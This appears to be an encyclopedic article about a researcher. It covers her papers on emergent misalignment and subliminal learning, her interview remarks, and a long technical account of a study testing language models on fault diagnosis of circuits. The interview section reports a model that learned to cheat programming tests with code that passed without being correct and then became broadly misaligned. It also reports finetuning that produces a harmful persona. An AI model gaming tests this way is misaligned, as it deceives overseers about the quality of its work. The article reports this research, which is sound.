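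| Paper | Her place among the authors | Authors credited with equal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| *Tell me about yourself* (January 2025) | Fourth of six | – |
| Emergent misalignment, ICML version (2025) | Fourth of eight | Betley, Tan, Warncke |
| Emergent misalignment, *Nature* version (January 2026) | Third of nine | Betley, Warncke, Sztyber-Betley |
| *Subliminal Learning*, first version (July 2025) | Fifth of eight | – |

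Sztyber-Betley's place in the author list changed between the two versions of the emergent misalignment paper. This is consistent with her having done a larger share of the later work, but neither version explains the change. Her place in the author lists of the other two papers does not show which parts she did.

Both versions list her under Warsaw University of Technology, and Betley and Evans under Truthful AI. When the university reported on the subliminal-learning article, it still gave her affiliation as its Faculty of Mechatronics, and it describes her safety research as a collaboration with Truthful AI. Science in Poland's *Narrow AI tuning can trigger harmful behavior, Warsaw study finds* places her at the university's new Centre for Credible AI, but the university's own announcement places her at the Institute of Automatic Control and Robotics, and in it she only recommends the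 centre's work.

That announcement also calls her a co-author of a second *Nature* paper, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. She had a smaller role in that paper as one of its listed contributors, a credit that the university says recognises work such as preparing or checking questions.

### Her public statements

In the Polish Press Agency interview, Sztyber-Betley offers what she calls a hypothesis about why emergent misalignment occurs. Models first learn from vast amounts of internet text, in which evil is a common theme, and only later learn what not to say. She suggests that training on one bad behaviour reinforces harmful traits the model acquired in the first stage. This agrees with the result for base models and with OpenAI's finding of a toxic persona.

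She is more certain about the future, saying that the evil part of these models "will emerge sooner or later". The experiments do not establish that. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, and the models trained on secure code gave almost none.

The interviewer also asked whether such traits could appear in ordinary chatbot conversations. Sztyber-Betley said yes, but her example involved further training rather than conversation: a cybersecurity company that trains a model to look for vulnerabilities. According to the ICML slides, the team could not reproduce the effect by showing a model examples within a conversation.

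She calls a later study by the AI company Anthropic "the most disturbing result I have seen" and cites it as evidence from more realistic conditions. By her account, a model in Anthropic's normal training environment learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing code that passed the tests without being correct, and then developed the same broad misalignment. This partly answers the objection that narrow finetuning is artificial, because nobody had assembled a set of harmful examples for the model to imitate.

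She doubts that filtering can solve the problem. Developers can remove specific knowledge from training data, such as how to build a bomb, but the concept of evil is harder to remove because it appears throughout history and literature. Filtering a model's inputs and outputs doesn't address the cause either, and she notes that the toxic persona appeared in the team's experiments despite such filters.

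She advises ordinary users to expect surprises, even from a model that has answered the same question correctly a thousand times. She also reminds them that large American companies control many of these models and often train them from a Western perspective. She told Warsaw University of Technology that the subliminal-learning study was "by far the strangest research project" she had taken part in. She thinks it matters in practice because developers increasingly train models on data from other models, and such data may carry signals that people cannot recognise.

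## Testing language models on fault diagnosis

Sztyber-Betley kept working on fault diagnosis after the first papers on emergent misalignment. In September 2025, she and seven co-authors combined her two fields in a study presented at DX, an annual diagnosis conference held that year in Nashville. *Are Diagnostic Concepts Within the Reach of LLMs?* (Sztyber-Betley, Chanthery and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a language model can turn a description of a system into the formal objects that diagnosis needs, and then work out which parts could have failed. The researchers tested the competence of OpenAI's models rather than their alignment, without finetuning them, and checked the answers against those of conventional programs.

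Two of the co-authors, Elodie Chanthery and Louise Travé-Massuyès of the LAAS-CNRS laboratory in Toulouse, had worked with her before. In *Process decomposition and test selection for distributed fault diagnosis* (2020), Chanthery, Sztyber and colleagues looked for ways to divide a large plant into subsystems with few connections between them while still being able to tell faults apart. In May 2025 the same four authors, with Sztyber-Betley as first author, published an algorithm for this problem in *Diagnosis test selection for distributed systems under communication and privacy constraints* and tested it on a water network.

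### From diagrams to equations

A conventional program can derive residuals from a plant's equations, but writing those equations is expensive expert work, and engineers must revise them whenever the plant changes. In her doctoral research, Sztyber avoided equations by using the graph of a process. In *Using Multi-Modal LLMs to Create Models for Fault Diagnosis*, Merkelbach, Diedrich and colleagues (2024) tried to have a language model write the equations. Sztyber-Betley was third of the seven authors. They presented the work in November 2024, so she was publishing on language models before her first alignment paper came out in January 2025.

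They gave a version of GPT-4 that accepts images a piping and instrumentation diagram, the standard drawing of a plant's tanks, pipes, valves and sensors. They also supplied the names of the variables and a list of faults. The model worked in five steps:

1. List the components and their connections.
2. Find the sensors.
3. Write the equations.
4. Match sensors to variables and add the faults.
5. Put the result into the format of the Fault Diagnosis Toolbox, a conventional program.

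The toolbox then derived the residuals, and the researchers evaluated them on simulated faults.

They repeated this 100 times for each of three tank systems. For a single tank, 93 of the 100 sets of equations loaded without errors, and 74% of those could detect a leak and a blocked valve and distinguish between them. For a three-tank system, only 2% of the usable sets could isolate both faults tested, and for a four-tank system none could isolate all four. GPT-4 misplaced sensors and confused connections in the larger diagrams. It also failed to write correct flow balances where pipes divide or join.

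Merkelbach and colleagues suggest generating several sets of equations and keeping a good one. If a share p of the usable sets works, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

This gives three sets for the single tank but 126 for the three-tank system, and someone must also recognise the good set. Some equations produced residuals that looked usable in theory but did not react to the right faults, and the researchers concluded that an expert still had to check the results.

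### From equations to a diagnosis

The 2025 study tests the steps that follow. Its starting point is structural analysis, the equation-based method that Sztyber had compared with graph methods in her 2011 survey. Sensors and control signals supply the known variables, while the others are unknown. An incidence matrix records which variables occur in which equation. The structural redundancy of a set of equations is

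ρ = number of equations − number of unknown variables

If ρ is 1, there is one more equation than the unknowns require, and engineers can use the extra equation as a check. A minimal structurally overdetermined (MSO) set has ρ = 1 and contains no smaller set with more equations than unknowns. Eliminating the unknowns from an MSO set usually leaves a formula that uses only known values, and its result is a residual.

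Sztyber-Betley and colleagues illustrate this with the polybox, a well-known example circuit in which three multipliers (M1, M2, M3) feed two adders (A1, A2). The inputs are A = 2, B = 2, C = 3, D = 3 and E = 2. The outputs F and G are also known, but the values T, U and W between the multipliers and adders are not.

| Component | Equation | Unknown variables |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | T = A × C | T |
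| M2 | U = B × D | U |
| M3 | W = C × E | W |
| A1 | F = T + U | T, U |
| A2 | G = U + W | U, W |

In a healthy circuit each multiplier gives 6, so both outputs should be 12. The observed values are F = 10 and G = 12.

All five equations together contain three unknowns. Their redundancy is therefore 2, one too many for an MSO set, but three smaller sets qualify:

| MSO set | Residual | Value |
|---|---|---|
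| M1, M2, A1 | A×C + B×D − F | 6 + 6 − 10 = 2 |
| M2, M3, A2 | B×D + C×E − G | 6 + 6 − 12 = 0 |
| M1, M3, A1, A2 | A×C − C×E − F + G | 6 − 6 − 10 + 12 = 2 |

The last residual does not involve M2, because U enters both outputs and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

If a residual is nonzero, at least one of the components it depends on is faulty, and that set of components is called a conflict. The polybox has two conflicts here, {M1, M2, A1} and {M1, M3, A1, A2}.

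A diagnosis must contain at least one component from every conflict, and it is minimal if no component can be left out. There are four minimal diagnoses: {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}. A fault in M1 alone explains both outputs if M1 gives 4 instead of 6. A fault in M2 alone does not, because it would lower G as well as F. But if M2 gives 4 and M3 gives 8, then F is 10 and G is 12, as observed. The zero residual does not prove that M2, M3 and A2 are working correctly, because two faults can cancel each other out.

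### How the researchers tested the models

The researchers wrote two sets of prompts. The "dedicated" prompts are for arithmetic and logic circuits and take the model through the whole diagnosis, from finding the MSO sets, to using the observed values to find conflicts, to computing the minimal diagnoses. The "broad" prompts are for continuous systems with differential equations, such as tanks, and ask only for the incidence matrix and the MSO sets. In a real plant, noise and gradually developing faults make it harder to decide whether a residual is really nonzero, so the researchers left that judgement to other tools.

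The language model carries out every step in both sets of prompts. Conventional algorithms supplied the correct answers used to mark its work. The Fault Diagnosis Toolbox produced the correct matrices, MSO sets and residuals, and a separate algorithm produced the correct diagnoses.

The study tested the models on 23 circuits built from adders, multipliers and logic gates, each with one to 15 components. All inputs and outputs were measured, and only components could fail, not sensors. Even the broad prompts were scored on these circuits. The abstract mentions the analysis of dynamic systems, but the study reports no test results for any, so its scores do not show how well the models handle systems such as tanks or boilers.

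The three models were:

- 4o-mini, a cheap general-purpose model, which could write and run Python code during the test
- o1, a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering
- o3-mini, a newer and cheaper reasoning model

In early trials, GPT-4o and 4o-mini scored close to zero on unfamiliar circuits unless they could run code. The researchers chose 4o-mini for the full test because it performed about as well as GPT-4o and cost less. They ran each test ten times with 4o-mini and o3-mini but only once with o1, which cost about $30 per round. They could not rule out that the reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, also ran code without showing it.

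### Scores and typical errors

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's answers that are correct) with recall (the share of correct answers that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For example, a model that finds three of the polybox's four diagnoses and adds no wrong ones has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 score of 0.86. The table gives average F1 scores where Sztyber-Betley and colleagues report them, and otherwise gives the ranking.

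| Task | 4o-mini with code | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidence matrix | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MSO sets | Lowest | Highest | Middle |
| Conflicts | – | Highest | 0.917 |
| Minimal diagnoses | – | – | 0.784 (highest) |

Building the incidence matrix only requires copying the unknown variables out of each equation. The reasoning models did this perfectly. 4o-mini found 91% of the correct variables but also listed known variables and faults, and it got no equation completely right.

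Finding MSO sets requires searching through combinations of equations, and both reasoning models did worse as circuits grew. 4o-mini's accuracy depended less on circuit size, which the researchers attribute to its use of code, but the model had trouble with circuits of only one component.

The models made a different error on the conflict task. They scored poorly when the observed values agreed with the equations and there was no conflict to find. An empty answer earned full marks in those cases, so the low scores suggest that the models reported nonexistent conflicts. In a plant, which runs normally most of the time, these errors would be false alarms.

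Computing the diagnoses was the most demanding task. A circuit with 15 components has 32,768 possible combinations of healthy and faulty parts, and the largest test circuits had up to 165 minimal diagnoses for one observation. Scores fell clearly as the number of minimal diagnoses rose. Scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.322 for o3-mini on this task.

The dedicated and broad prompts gave similar results for MSO sets, although the dedicated ones contained much more explanation. The comparison is imperfect because the reasoning models ran at high effort with the dedicated prompts and at medium effort with the broad ones, and the broad prompts also supplied a correct incidence matrix. The dedicated prompt, as printed in the paper, also swaps the labels of the polybox's two adders, so two of its three example answers do not meet the definition given just above them. If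 the models received the prompt in that form, the mistake may have lowered their scores.

Each step was also tested separately, with correct input even when the model had failed the previous step. This shows which skill is weak, but not how often a model working on its own from the equations would reach the right diagnosis. Errors in the MSO sets would carry over into the conflicts and then into the diagnoses.

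Sztyber-Betley and colleagues found the reasoning models surprisingly good at tasks they were not primarily designed for. They still concluded that language models were not an alternative to diagnosis algorithms, because they were not accurate enough. The quality of the answers also varied greatly from run to run, the response time had no firm limit, and cost was another drawback. Existing algorithms already solve these circuit problems exactly, so a language model would save engineers more work by producing the equations, which GPT-4 had done unreliably for larger plants in 2024.

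### Newer models and later work

The scores are for three models that OpenAI released between July 2024 and January 2025, all since superseded. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini shortly before the researchers submitted their paper, and the researchers expected further improvement. The circuits, prompts and code are public, so others can repeat the test. A fair repeat would need new circuits, however, because the correct solutions are also public and newer models may have been trained on them.

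Evidence from a related field suggests how much may have changed. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models, released from late 2024 onwards, on logical proofs that a program can check. The models had improved very rapidly, and the best were strong on several basic tasks. In May 2026 the hardest tasks, including those that require reasoning about many combinations at once, were still far from solved. Finding every minimal diagnosis of a large circuit requires similar reasoning, although proof scores cannot be converted into diagnosis scores.

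Another option is to leave the calculation to conventional programs. Sztyber-Betley and colleagues propose that a language model could coordinate specialised services, one for structural analysis and another for computing diagnoses. It would connect to them through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Liang and Sin (2026), in *A Large Language Model Enhanced Fault Diagnosis Framework for Chemical Processes*, tested a similar approach by adding a language model to existing diagnostic algorithms without changing them. They found that calling the tools reliably and accounting for uncertainty mattered more than model size.

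Sztyber-Betley also helps to organise the conference's diagnosis competition, which is not specifically for language models. She co-wrote *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* (Pill, Jung and colleagues, 2025), and University College Cork's *DX 2026* website lists her among the 2026 organisers. The 2026 competition added a circuit benchmark, in which contestants had to find only the diagnoses with the fewest faulty components, within a time limit. For the polybox, these would be {M1} and {A1}. Another benchmark, led by her co-author Michał Syfert, involves detecting both faults and cyber-attacks in a boiler's superheaters, the problem she worked on in 2023 and 2024.
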